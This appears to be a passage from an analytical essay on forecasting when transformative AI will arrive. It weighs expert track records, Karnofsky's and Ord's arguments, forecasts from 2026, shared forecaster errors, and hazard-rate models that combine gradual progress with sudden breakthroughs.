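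Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on any of this. He thinks an AI good enough to take over AI research would already be good at nearly everything else, so the critical change would have happened before the feedback began. The feedback route would also be more visible. AI companies know how much of their own research they have automated and could tell governments, whereas nobody may be tracking an obscure algorithm.

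### Whether experts would see it coming

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that people who work on a technology often have no idea whether a breakthrough is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was 50 years away, and they flew in 1903. In 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, but he produced one three years later.

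Yudkowsky thinks experts misjudge how far away a breakthrough is because they go by how hard it feels with their current tools. Not knowing how to build an airplane feels much the same 50 years before someone builds one as it does two years before. But tools improve quickly. In 2017 he estimated that one computer science graduate could do in a week anything the whole field had managed with neural networks about five years earlier.

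The date of a breakthrough also depends on the few people who know the most, and everyone else has less information. Fermi was no longer a skeptic by the time his reactor was three months away, but physicists outside the project could not know what he knew. People further from the work can make much worse predictions. About ten weeks before the Wrights flew, The New York Times suggested that a working flying machine might take one to ten million years, according to *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page that accompanies a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

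Yudkowsky once asked a panel of well-known AI researchers, who had mostly agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a score of 80–90% on Winograd schemas, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. A recent result had been 50–60%, and within a few months another reached about 70%. The forecast had not failed when Yudkowsky described it, but it no longer looked very safe.

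Yudkowsky's essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence" takes its title from a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room while students answered a questionnaire. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke. A fire alarm helps because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, and that saying it was even ten years away might become respectable only when it was very near. Forecasters now publish dates one or two years away without much embarrassment. Either he was wrong about how long people would stay quiet or AGI is very near, and we can't tell which from the change in attitudes.

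His historical examples are weaker than they look. Aird (2020) re-examined them in *Failures in technology forecasting?* after Ord had used them in a book. Fermi had called a chain reaction a "remote possibility", and explained that he meant 10%. If one in ten of the things he considered 10% likely came true, he was forecasting well. The evidence for Wright's remark is a speech he gave in 1908, when he had good reason to make the story dramatic. Even if he did say it, he may just have been frustrated. The page accompanying Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives Wright's prediction as a thousand years instead of 50, which is another reason to doubt the example.

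Rutherford's dismissal annoyed another physicist, Leo Szilard, who set out to prove him wrong and came up with the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Aird thinks this makes the failed forecast less surprising, because it helped cause its own failure. A commenter replied that this makes technology look even harder to predict. That seems right, since Rutherford could hardly have known his remark would have that effect.

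How the stories were chosen is a bigger problem than any of these details. Suppose experts have called 1,000 technologies impossible or distant and were right about 990 of them. The ten errors would still be more than enough for an essay. As Aird points out, someone looking for a handful of striking failures could probably find them whether experts were usually right or usually wrong. The stories prove that confident experts can miss a breakthrough shortly before it happens, but not that they often do.

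Collections of breakthroughs that experts failed to foresee leave out the breakthroughs that people predicted and never got. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) grew out of an impression that a dramatic and seemingly overconfident belief about technology had guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage of his career, though Garfinkel wasn't sure he could defend so broad a claim. Yudkowsky himself assumes that enthusiasts were announcing the arrival of flight and nuclear energy decades too early. If planners can't trust experts to rule out a breakthrough, they can't trust experts to predict one either.

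Not knowing how to build a technology doesn't mean it is decades away. Szilard foresaw the chain reaction before anyone else, but when he warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he couldn't have known that the first bomb would be ready to test in six years. *Technology Forecasting*, an essay on the website of the writer Gwern, describes a related error, in which pessimists doubt a technology because they see a problem with one route to it, even though only one of many possible routes has to work. If a missing idea, a threshold and a feedback loop each had an independent 1% chance of transforming the world in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so would be just under 3%. They aren't fully independent, because faster AI research would make all three more likely.

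If the planner sees no sign of a breakthrough, how much she should lower her 3% estimate depends on how often breakthroughs give visible signs in advance. If half gave a visible sign a year ahead, and there were no false alarms, seeing nothing would lower her estimate for the next year to about 1.5%. If one in ten did, it would fall only to about 2.7%. The smaller reduction is more reasonable for a missing idea of the kind Byrnes describes. For a feedback loop inside a few large companies, the right reduction depends on how much those companies disclose.

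## The case for a wide distribution

The planner could accept most of the case for gradual progress and still be unable to rule out a sudden breakthrough from a missing idea or a feedback loop. Some forecasters think nobody knows enough to pick a narrow range of dates, so a reasonable forecast has to take both the next few years and the distant decades seriously. In 2016, when the foundation Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a priority, Holden Karnofsky argued for giving weight to the early dates. Toby Ord has since argued for the whole range.

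### Karnofsky's 10%

Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036, then 20 years away, at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that the most thorough investigation possible would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. Both numbers are lower limits, so they don't amount to a timeline distribution. They are also well below the planner's estimate. Spread evenly over 20 years, 10% is about 0.5% a year, while her 3% a year for breakthroughs alone compounds to 46% over the same period.

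Karnofsky found surveys and trends of little help. In the best survey he knew of, from 2014, leading AI researchers estimated when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median date for a 10% chance was 2024 and the mean was 2034. Both dates fit his estimate, but he thought the respondents were answering off the cuff. Their dates could be too early, because he suspected that people who engage with such questions are unusually enthusiastic about AI, or too late, if they were extrapolating from decades when the field had far less money and far fewer people. As for trends, computers either already had the processing power of a human brain or might well have it within 20 years, but that was little guide to what they would be able to do.

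He put more weight on whether AI needs many specialized ideas or only a few general ones. Different activities, such as studying physics and writing a memo, may or may not require different algorithms. If they do, a machine scientist would need one method for reading papers, another for choosing questions and another for designing experiments, and researchers would have to invent each one. If the brain instead reuses a small set of algorithms, one advance could improve many abilities at once. Byrnes's argument about the cortex is a strong version of the second view. Karnofsky thought that neuroscience and AI research were compatible with either view.

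Recent results had made the second view more plausible. Deep learning had transformed image recognition. Deep networks cut the error rate on a standard speech transcription test from about 24% to 16% in 2011, and it fell to about 8% by 2015. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, four games to one. Another system learned to play many Atari video games about as well as people, without being tuned for each game. Much the same approach worked on all of these very different tasks. Karnofsky concluded that deep learning, plus perhaps one to three more breakthroughs of similar scope, might be enough for transformative AI.

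Going from a handful of successes in Go, video games and transcription to doing a scientist's work is a big step. Games have a score, and a computer can easily compare a transcript with the correct one, but much of a scientist's work has no known answer to check against. Karnofsky acknowledged that deep learning had not often matched people when researchers applied it to newer tasks, such as answering questions.

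He also looked for obstacles. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, three young AI researchers and friends of his, worked with three others to list the kinds of reasoning that machines could not yet reproduce. It wasn't clear that the list was long or that any item on it would require decades of trial and error, and several items might turn out to have the same solution. Unsupervised learning, in which a system learns from unlabeled data, seemed like it could be very difficult and slow the field down. It turned out to be less of an obstacle than they feared, since language models learn mostly by predicting unlabeled text. Together, the researchers' own estimates pointed to a chance of at least 10%.

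Karnofsky concluded that none of his sources gave him a good reason to go below 10%. How convincing this is depends on one's starting probability. Suppose that a search like his is twice as likely to find no obstacle if transformative AI is less than 20 years away than if it is further off. Finding no obstacle would then raise a starting probability of 5% to about 9.5%, but would raise one of 1% to only about 2%.

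A skeptic might well start at 1%, because a change as large as the industrial revolution is an extraordinary thing to predict. Karnofsky answered that there had been two such changes in the past 10,000 years, one of them within the past 300. Two changes in 10,000 years gives a 0.4% chance of one in any 20-year period, while one in 300 years gives about 7%. The base rate can therefore support very different starting points, depending on the period chosen, and it covers changes from every cause, not just AI.

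His better defense is that he would have given a much lower number if the investigation had turned up a longer and more varied list of open problems, or if his advisers had been more doubtful. He also put the chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years at 5% or less, because he could name several slow steps along the way, so he wasn't giving 10% to everything he couldn't rule out. But as he admitted, the 10% still depended heavily on the judgment of a few friends, including Amodei and Olah, who later helped found Anthropic.

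### Ord's argument for broad timelines

Karnofsky mainly wanted to show that early dates deserved attention. Ord's *Broad Timelines* covers the whole distribution, starting from the fact that well-informed people still disagree after years of argument. In 80,000 Hours' *Where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview published in August 2026, Ord told the host, Rob Wiblin, that AI researchers, psychologists and economists each know things that the others don't. Economists, for example, have studied several earlier waves of automation. An expert who disagrees with another will have the worse picture about half the time. Anyone who forecasts a narrow range of dates has to treat many of these people as almost certainly wrong.

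Expert disagreement supports a wide distribution most strongly when a planner has no good way of telling which expert is right. If she finds that one expert has ignored the past year of results, she can give that expert's forecast less weight. But to justify a narrow range, she would need to find that kind of mistake in most of the forecasts she disagreed with, and few people know enough about all the relevant fields to do that.

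Ord also points out that the experts' own forecasts are wide. Daniel Kokotajlo has a reputation for short timelines, but the 80% interval of his early-2026 forecast stretched from 2027 to beyond 2050. By the time of the interview he had moved to earlier dates, with a 10% chance within nine months, a median about four years away and a 90% chance within 14 years. Ord cites about ten other forecasts collected by the research group Epoch AI, each with an 80% interval more than 50 years long.

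In the interview, Ord measured width by dividing the time until the late date by the time until the early one, which gives a factor of about 20 for Kokotajlo. This ratio can make a forecast sound vaguer than it is. An interval from one month to 20 months has the same ratio, but a planner with a five-year project would find it very informative. Measured in years, Kokotajlo's newer interval is about 13 years long, much shorter than his old one. Ord's interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a median of 2038.

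Ord also gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years. This figure, his median and his 80% interval are enough to estimate roughly what chance he gives it of arriving in any particular year, if it hasn't arrived before then.

| Period | Ord's probability that it arrives then | Average chance per year, if it hasn't arrived yet |
|---|---|---|
| Years 1–3 | 10% | 3.5% |
| Years 4–5 | 10% | 5.7% |
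| Years 6–12 | 30% | 6.5% |
| Years 13–100 | 40% | 1.8% |

The planner's 3% a year for a sudden breakthrough would account for nearly all the probability Ord assigns to the next three years, leaving almost none for steady progress. If she keeps the 3% and also thinks steady progress could transform the world before 2030, she has to assign more probability to those early years than he does.

The annual chance falls after 2038 because a long wait would suggest that building larger systems is not enough. Ord thinks that if much larger systems have not transformed the world by the mid-2030s, AI may need new ideas, and nobody can predict when those will come.

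### Why it could take until 2040 or longer

Wiblin found it hard to believe that AI could take until 2040, given how capable it already is and how much more computing power there will be by then. Ord replied that nobody knows how far AI still has to go. AI has repeatedly gone from failing almost every question on a test to answering nearly all of them, and researchers then found that it still lacked plenty of abilities. He used to think one more such test might be enough, but now wonders whether there could be ten.

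The same problem affects the best-known trend in AI. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take a human expert. Even if the horizon keeps growing exponentially, no particular length clearly corresponds to transformative AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say they don't know what horizon would correspond to the narrower milestone of fully automated coding, or whether any finite horizon would.

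Uncertainty about the required horizon doesn't automatically add decades to a forecast, however. Kokotajlo estimated in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) that the horizon was doubling every four months. At that pace, a forecaster who was wrong about the required horizon by a factor of 1,000 would be off by about ten doublings, or three years and four months. If each doubling took a year, the same mistake would put the forecast off by ten years. The late end of Ord's distribution therefore depends on the trend slowing down or on the horizon being the wrong thing to measure.

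Ord expects growth in computing power for AI to slow around 2030. It has been fast partly because companies have spent more and more, and partly because chip factories have switched from making phone chips to making AI chips. Neither can go on forever, and building new factories takes much longer than switching existing ones. He also notes that the biggest recent gains came in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check each answer and the system can practice enormous numbers of times. The same training would be less practical for running a café, because the AI might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés before it learned.

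People may also decide not to build transformative AI. Ord thinks the possibility of an international moratorium alone gives at least a 10% chance that it won't exist by 2040.

The slowdown in computing power is the easiest of these to check, because chip production is visible years ahead. The café problem is harder to judge. If AI learns to pick up new jobs from very little experience, as Cotra suggested it might, much of the probability on late dates disappears.

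### Forecasts in late 2026

Several prominent forecasts from the second half of 2026 are much earlier than Ord's. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He has proposed a demanding standard, the "Einstein test", in which an AI that knows only what people knew in 1911 would have to come up with general relativity. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the same company, gives a 65% chance of reaching an easier standard, which he calls "Minimal AGI", before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026 in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

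On the forecasting site Metaculus, about 1,800 people have predicted when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, the system must have physical skill as well as intelligence, because it has to be able to assemble a complicated model car. The table's figure is from early 2026, before much of that year's progress.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | "Minimal AGI", roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 65% before 2028 |
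| AI Futures Project | AI researchers that a company would rather keep than all its human ones | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| AI Futures Project | AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis | AGI with human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years, so by about 2029 |
| Metaculus | First general AI system, including robotic skill | August 2032 |
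| Toby Ord | AI that could take over the world if misaligned and is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |

Legg and Ord could both be right, because AI might match ordinary people at mental tasks in 2027 and take another decade to double the rate of scientific progress. The forecasts from Hassabis and the AI Futures Project are harder to reconcile with Ord's, because AI that outperformed the best experts at nearly everything would probably speed up science a good deal within a few years. Ord's distribution allows for that, but only at its early end.

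### False width from mixed thresholds

Combining all the forecasts in the table into one distribution would exaggerate the uncertainty. Suppose two people agree that Minimal AGI will arrive in 2028 and transformative AI in 2036. If one gives 2028 as the date for "AGI" and the other gives 2036, they will seem to disagree by eight years. Averaging their forecasts would give 2032, a year in which neither expects either milestone.

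The problem has become worse as AI has improved. In September 2026, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, agreed that "we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man defined the term. Ord wouldn't call today's models AGI, partly because they can't run a café profitably, but he told Wiblin that he couldn't prove that someone who disagreed was wrong. He thinks AGI is no longer a good thing to forecast, and praised the AI Futures Project for giving separate dates for several milestones.

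Another difference is whether a forecast is about when AI *could* exist or when it *will*. The AI Futures Project's date for automated researchers assumes that nobody deliberately slows down. If the planner thought there was a 60% chance of such AI by the end of 2027 on that assumption, and a 25% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, her actual forecast would be 45%. Wiblin said he pays more attention to when AI becomes feasible, since governments have to decide what to do about it by then. Ord thinks most people need to know when it will exist. A researcher working on a new safety method, for example, gains time from a moratorium whatever the reason for it. Ord also complained that people who forecast when AI could exist can never find out that they were wrong. The planner needs a forecast of when AI will exist, because her projects have to produce results before the world changes.

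Mixed thresholds don't explain all of the disagreement. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Cotra and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were very different, though their distributions overlapped a lot. Asking the same people the same question repeatedly also helps separate changes of mind from changes of definition. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question about AGI that the institute had first asked its panel in the summer of 2025.

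### Experts who share their sources

Ord's argument from disagreement uses the gaps between experts' forecasts as a rough guide to how wrong they might be. This guide can fail if the experts rely on the same evidence. Suppose ten forecasters are each typically off by ten years. The table shows how far apart their forecasts would be, and how accurate their average would be, depending on how much of their error (measured as variance) they share.

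| Error in common | Typical gap between a forecaster and the group's average | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 years | 3 years |
| Half | 7 years | 7 years |
| 90% | 3 years | 9.5 years |

When forecasters' errors are independent, their forecasts vary widely but the average is quite accurate, so a planner who took the full spread as their own uncertainty would be too uncertain. When forecasters mostly share the same errors, they agree closely but are nearly all wrong in the same way, and adding more forecasters would barely help.

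AI forecasters share a lot of evidence. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues called METR's time-horizon trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting when AI will automate coding. Cotra used the same trend for her predictions about software in 2026. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts much earlier, and the biggest reason was METR's report on the faster pace of progress at Anthropic. If METR has made a mistake, all of these forecasts are likely to be wrong in the same direction.

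Forecasters have already made shared errors, and recently they have underestimated the pace of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what happened over 18 months. AI experts, the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records of predicting world events, all expected slower progress than occurred, so the range of predictions across these groups did not include the actual outcome.

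Even a forecaster who gives a range can make it too narrow. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance that it would be between 15 and 40 hours. In March, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for a model released only two and a half months after the previous leader, whose horizon was about five hours. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. Still, Cotra, who had not expected to reconsider her forecasts so soon, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that they already felt much too conservative.

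The AI Futures Project's forecasts have also moved a lot. The group's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model. By April 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November, METR's report implied that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had put the chance of that much acceleration by November at under 4%. Lifland and colleagues could not say with confidence where their model had gone wrong. If a group that works on this question full-time can be so surprised in three months, planners shouldn't put much trust in a narrow range.

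Ord's two arguments, from expert disagreement and from wide individual forecasts, also overlap more than they seem to. Forecasters often widen their own distributions because they know that others disagree with them, so the two are partly the same evidence. Counting both in full would make the planner's distribution too wide.

### When a wide distribution ignores evidence

Wiblin worried that some wide forecasts are less careful than they look. The AI Futures Project has spent much more time modeling fast scenarios than slow ones, so the late end of its forecasts might be little more than an admission that AI could take a lot longer. The reason for expecting a delay also matters, because AI could arrive equally late if it needs vastly more computing power or if a war destroys civilization, and those two possibilities call for different plans.

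Ord thought most of the forecasters were estimating when AI would be possible if business went on as usual, and he doubted that they had wars much in mind. He didn't really answer the complaint that they had thought less about late dates. His own reasons for expecting delays partly make up for this by showing that a long wait is plausible, but they don't establish how probable it is. He doesn't explain in the interview why the 90% date should be 100 years away instead of 50.

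A wide distribution is also hard to prove wrong. Ord's 80% interval, for example, would cover an arrival in either 2030 or 2110. A better test is whether the forecast changes when important evidence arrives. The average forecast on Metaculus passed that test, since the expected wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five over five years. A forecaster who had "no idea" at both the start and end of that period would have failed it.

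Suppose the planner started with Ord's curve and thought that a speed-up as large as the one in METR's report was three times as likely if transformative AI is less than three years away as if it is further away. Her probability for the next three years should rise from 10% to 25%. If she left the shape of the rest of the curve alone, her median would move from 2038 to about 2035, and her 80% interval would run from about 1 year to about 90 years. The early end of her distribution would change a great deal but the late end would hardly move, because the pace of research in 2026 is weak evidence about how long the world would wait if that pace turned out not to be enough.

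## How to put both routes into one distribution

The planner has a date for steady progress and a yearly chance of a breakthrough. To combine them, she can work out the chance that neither route has transformed the world by a given date, and subtract it from 100%. She can't add the two routes' probabilities, because if each had a 60% chance by that date, the sum would be 120%.

### The formula for two routes

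Let *G*(*t*) be the chance that gradual progress has produced transformative AI by year *t*. Let *h* be the hazard rate of a breakthrough that produces it at once, meaning the chance that this happens in the next year if it hasn't happened yet. The chance of going *t* years without such a breakthrough is e^(−*ht*), where e is about 2.718. If the routes are independent, the chance that neither has succeeded is the product of their separate chances of failure, so:

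P(by *t*) = 1 − (1 − *G*(*t*)) × e^(−*ht*)

Strictly, *h* is a continuous rate, but at 2% the chance over a full year is 1.98%, so the difference hardly matters.

Statisticians use the same rule for competing risks. *Nonparametric Bayesian Lomax delegate racing for survival analysis with competing risks* (Zhang and Zhou, 2018) gives the example of a patient with both diabetes and cancer, who dies when the first of the two diseases becomes fatal. If the risks are independent, the chances of survival multiply and the hazards add. A 2% breakthrough hazard therefore adds two percentage points to the hazard from gradual progress in a given year.

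Suppose gradual progress has a median of 12 years and a 10% chance of producing transformative AI within five. A lognormal curve, which is a bell curve drawn on the logarithm of the waiting time, fits both numbers and gives a 90% chance within about 29 years. If *h*, the rate of sudden breakthroughs, is 2% per year, the chance of transformative AI by either route within five years is 1 − 0.90 × e^(−0.1), or about 19%.

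| Years from now | Gradual progress alone | Breakthrough alone | Either route |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4% | 4% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| 10 | 39% | 18% | 50% |
| 20 | 77% | 33% | 85% |
| 30 | 91% | 45% | 95% |

Including the chance of a breakthrough nearly doubles the five-year probability but moves the median only from 12 years to about 10. It adds 11 percentage points by year 10, which the gradual curve would have gained by itself over the next two years because it is still climbing by more than five points a year. The gradual curve is almost flat in the first few years, so a similar number of points makes a much bigger difference then.

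In this example, the breakthrough comes first in only about a quarter of all futures, but it accounts for about half of the arrivals within five years and nearly all of those within two. Comparing only the medians could therefore make it seem less important than it is.

The planner's own numbers give a similar result. If her gradual curve has the same shape but a median of 2040, it gives about a 7% chance within five years. Adding her 3% annual chance of a breakthrough raises that to about 20% and moves her median to early 2037.

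She has to exclude from *G* the breakthroughs she counts in *h*. A trend line fitted to past AI progress already includes the effect of many discoveries, so extending it assumes that discoveries of that size will continue. Only a discovery that would carry AI far above the trend belongs in *h*. Ord's curve and most other published forecasts cover every route to transformative AI, so adding a breakthrough hazard to one of them would count breakthroughs twice.

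### When the routes affect each other

The two routes are not independent, since more money, chips and automated researchers would help both, but this matters less for the early years than one might expect. By year 5, gradual progress has a 10% chance and a breakthrough 9.5%. The combined chance would be 19.5% if the two never happened in the same future, and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible. Assuming independence gives 18.6%, close to the top of that range, because the chance of both is then under 1%.

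Even a strong link between the routes may not change the total much. Suppose AI research is equally likely to be in a fast world or a slow one. In the fast world, the five-year chances are 19% for gradual progress and 17% for a breakthrough, and in the slow world they are 1% and 2%. The averages are the same as before, and the combined chance is 17.9%. But the link does change how much the planner should learn from evidence. If she found out she was in the fast world, her five-year figure would rise to 33%, and if she found out she was in the slow one, it would fall to 3%. METR's report of faster progress at Anthropic should therefore raise her estimates for both routes.

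A permanent international ban would block both routes. If the planner thought there was a 10% chance of one starting now, she would multiply every figure in the "either route" column by 0.9. Her five-year chance would fall only from 19% to 17%, and her median would be about a year later. But her cumulative probability would never quite reach 90%, so her 80% interval would have no upper end.

Gradual progress may also make a breakthrough more likely, because better AI helps people look for missing ideas. In that case *h* rises over time, and the planner should replace *ht* in the formula with the hazard added up over the years. If *h* rises steadily from 1% to 3% over a decade, the ten-year figure stays at 50%, but the five-year figure drops from 19% to about 16%. A forecaster who expects AI to find the missing idea should therefore put less of the breakthrough's probability on the next few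 years.

Some discoveries would speed up progress without transforming the world by themselves. If gradual progress needed 12 years and a discovery in year 2 doubled its pace, the remaining 10 years would take 5, and transformative AI would arrive in year 7. The planner can allow for this by moving some of *G* earlier. Putting the discovery in *h* would wrongly date the transformation to year 2.

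### Why an unknown hazard produces a fat tail

Nobody knows the breakthrough hazard, and a forecaster who replaces it with a single number loses some of the uncertainty. Suppose it is equally likely to be 10% or 1% a year, which averages 5.5%. The chance of going 20 years without a breakthrough is 12% if the hazard is 10% and 82% if it is 1%. After 20 years without one, the forecaster should therefore put about 87% on the lower hazard, which brings the average down to 2.2%.

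The estimated hazard has fallen even though neither possible hazard changed. *Properties and Applications of some Distributions derived from Frullani's integral* (2014) explains the general pattern. When a forecast mixes fast and slow processes, after a long wait the fast ones have usually already produced their events, so the slowest ones determine what happens next.

A smooth version of this allows every hazard from zero upward, with low ones more likely and an average of 5% a year. If the probabilities follow an exponential curve, averaging e^(−*ht*) over all of them gives a simple formula for the chance of still waiting after *t* years:

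20 ÷ (20 + *t*)

This is what Zhang and Zhou call a Lomax distribution, a type of Pareto distribution. Its hazard is 1 ÷ (20 + *t*), which starts at 5% a year and falls to 1% after 80 years.

The median wait is 20 years, because 20 ÷ 40 is a half. A fixed hazard of about 3.5% a year has the same median but a very different shape.

| Years from now | Still waiting, fixed hazard | Still waiting, unknown hazard |
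|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84% | 80% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 50 | 18% | 29% |
| 100 | 3% | 17% |
| 200 | 0.1% | 9% |

The chance that AI arrives within five years is 16% with the fixed hazard and 20% with the unknown one. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after a century is 3% with the fixed hazard and 17% with the unknown one. Uncertainty about the rate adds probability at both ends of the distribution, because the hazard might be high enough to bring AI very soon or so low that it takes centuries.

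The unknown hazard gives the distribution a fat tail at the late end. The chance of still waiting halves every 20 years with the fixed hazard, but with the unknown one it falls only from 17% to 14% between years 100 and 120. The average wait is about 29 years for the fixed hazard, while the unknown hazard has no finite average because the very long waits add too much. A forecaster with a fat-tailed distribution should report a median and an interval, since an expected year might not exist.

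The extra probability at the early end depends on holding the *median* at 20 years. A fixed hazard with the same *average* as the unknown one, 5% a year, would give a 22% probability within five years, slightly more than the unknown hazard gives. So not knowing the hazard isn't automatically a reason to expect AI sooner. It makes the late tail fatter in either comparison.

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, used an unknown hazard as one argument for a Pareto distribution. They were forecasting when researchers would have a clear path to AGI, rather than AGI itself, and gave that a 13% chance of happening within 30 years. *New Paper*, an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes their conclusion that a Pareto distribution justified much more emphasis on short-term strategies than a bell curve with the same median. For example, if the median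 is 20 years, a bell curve with a standard deviation of five years puts only about 0.1% on the next five years, compared with 20% for the unknown hazard.

### What to learn from uneventful years

Suppose ten years pass without transformative AI. The three kinds of forecast change differently, though all started with a median of 20 years. The table gives each one's chance of arrival in the five years after that.

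| Forecast | Now | After 10 uneventful years | After 20 | After 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hazard | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| Unknown hazard | 20% | 14% | 11% | 9% |
| Bell curve | 0.1% | 14% | 68% | 94% |

With a fixed hazard, the forecaster learns nothing from waiting, and the median remaining wait stays at 20 years. With an unknown hazard, ten quiet years suggest that the hazard is low, and the median remaining wait grows from 20 years to 30. With the bell curve, the remaining wait shrinks to about ten years, because the forecaster is fairly sure of the date and it is now closer. After ten years the bell curve and the unknown hazard both give 14%, but the bell curve's figure is rising and the unknown hazard's is falling.

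The bell curve's 94% after 30 years is hard to believe. The curve gave AI a 98% chance of arriving by then, so the forecaster should suspect that the curve was wrong. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), an online discussion, allows for this by starting with a 10% chance that AI will never come. It then calculates how confident someone should still be that AI will ever come if there is none by 2070. Confidence starts at 90% and falls further when the forecast is more precise. It falls to 17% with a bell curve centered on 2050 and a standard deviation of ten years, but only to 69% with a constant hazard and an average wait of 50 years from 2000. If AI needs five separate steps, with the same average wait in total, confidence falls to 61%.

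Confidence that something will ever happen can fall while the chance that it will happen in the next period rises. Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, use the example of a letter that has an 80% chance of being somewhere in a desk with eight drawers. Before the search, each drawer has a 10% chance of containing it. After seven empty drawers, the chance that the letter is in the desk has dropped to 33%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen to 33%, because only one drawer is left. Similarly, a forecaster who thinks AI will come by 2050 or not at all could reasonably become less confident each year that it will ever come, but more confident that it will come in the next year. This pattern doesn't hold for an unknown hazard rate with no deadline, because no year is the last in which AI could come.

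The two-route forecast behaves more like the bell curve at first. In the example with a 12-year median for gradual progress and a 2% hazard, if ten years passed without transformative AI, the planner's estimated chance of its arriving in the next five years would rise from 19% to 44%. That increase makes sense if AI had kept improving and was now close to the threshold. If AI had stopped improving in 2028, she should replace the gradual curve. "Uneventful" here means only that transformative AI has not arrived, so a forecaster who knows more should use that information.

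### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Tom Davidson (2021) examined what someone could forecast about AGI from very little information. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field, and heard only how much effort went into it each year and that AGI had not arrived. Davidson was forecasting AGI, not transformative AI, and required it to cost no more than a human doing the same work.

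Davidson started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed for predicting whether the sun will rise. After *n* failures and no successes, the rule gives the next attempt a chance of 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). By 2020, AI researchers had failed for 64 years, so the chance for the next year was 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 was about 20%. But the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% within ten. He thought this was far too optimistic for such an ambitious project, and that the 20% estimate was too high for the same reason.

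He replaced the rule with a more flexible one with four inputs. The most important is the chance of success on the first attempt. Another, which he calls the number of "virtual successes", controls how quickly failures lower the estimate. The other two are when serious attempts began and what counts as an attempt.

With one virtual success and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the yearly chance after *n* failed years is 1 ÷ (300 + *n*). The chance that AGI has still not arrived after *n* years is 299 ÷ (299 + *n*), which is the earlier fat-tailed curve with 299 in place of 20. By the end of 2020 the yearly chance had fallen only to about 1 in 365, which gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Sixty-five years of failure would not surprise someone who expected AGI to take centuries. People who argue that AGI must be far away because researchers have failed for decades are therefore relying mostly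 on how hard they thought the problem was to begin with.

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with other difficult goals. He listed 11 big achievements in science and technology, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for the failures that such a list leaves out. Famous mathematical conjectures had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year. He considered all these comparisons fairly weak and thought anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 was reasonable.

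The definition of an attempt also made a large difference. If every calendar year is one attempt, the central estimate for AGI by 2036 is 4%. If an attempt is a 1% increase in the total years of work that AI researchers have done, it is 8%, because the field has been growing quickly. If an attempt is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run, it is 15%. Davidson gave the three definitions equal initial weight, along with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at 8% by 2036. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) reports that his distribution reaches 10% around 2044 and doesn't reach 50% until after 2100.

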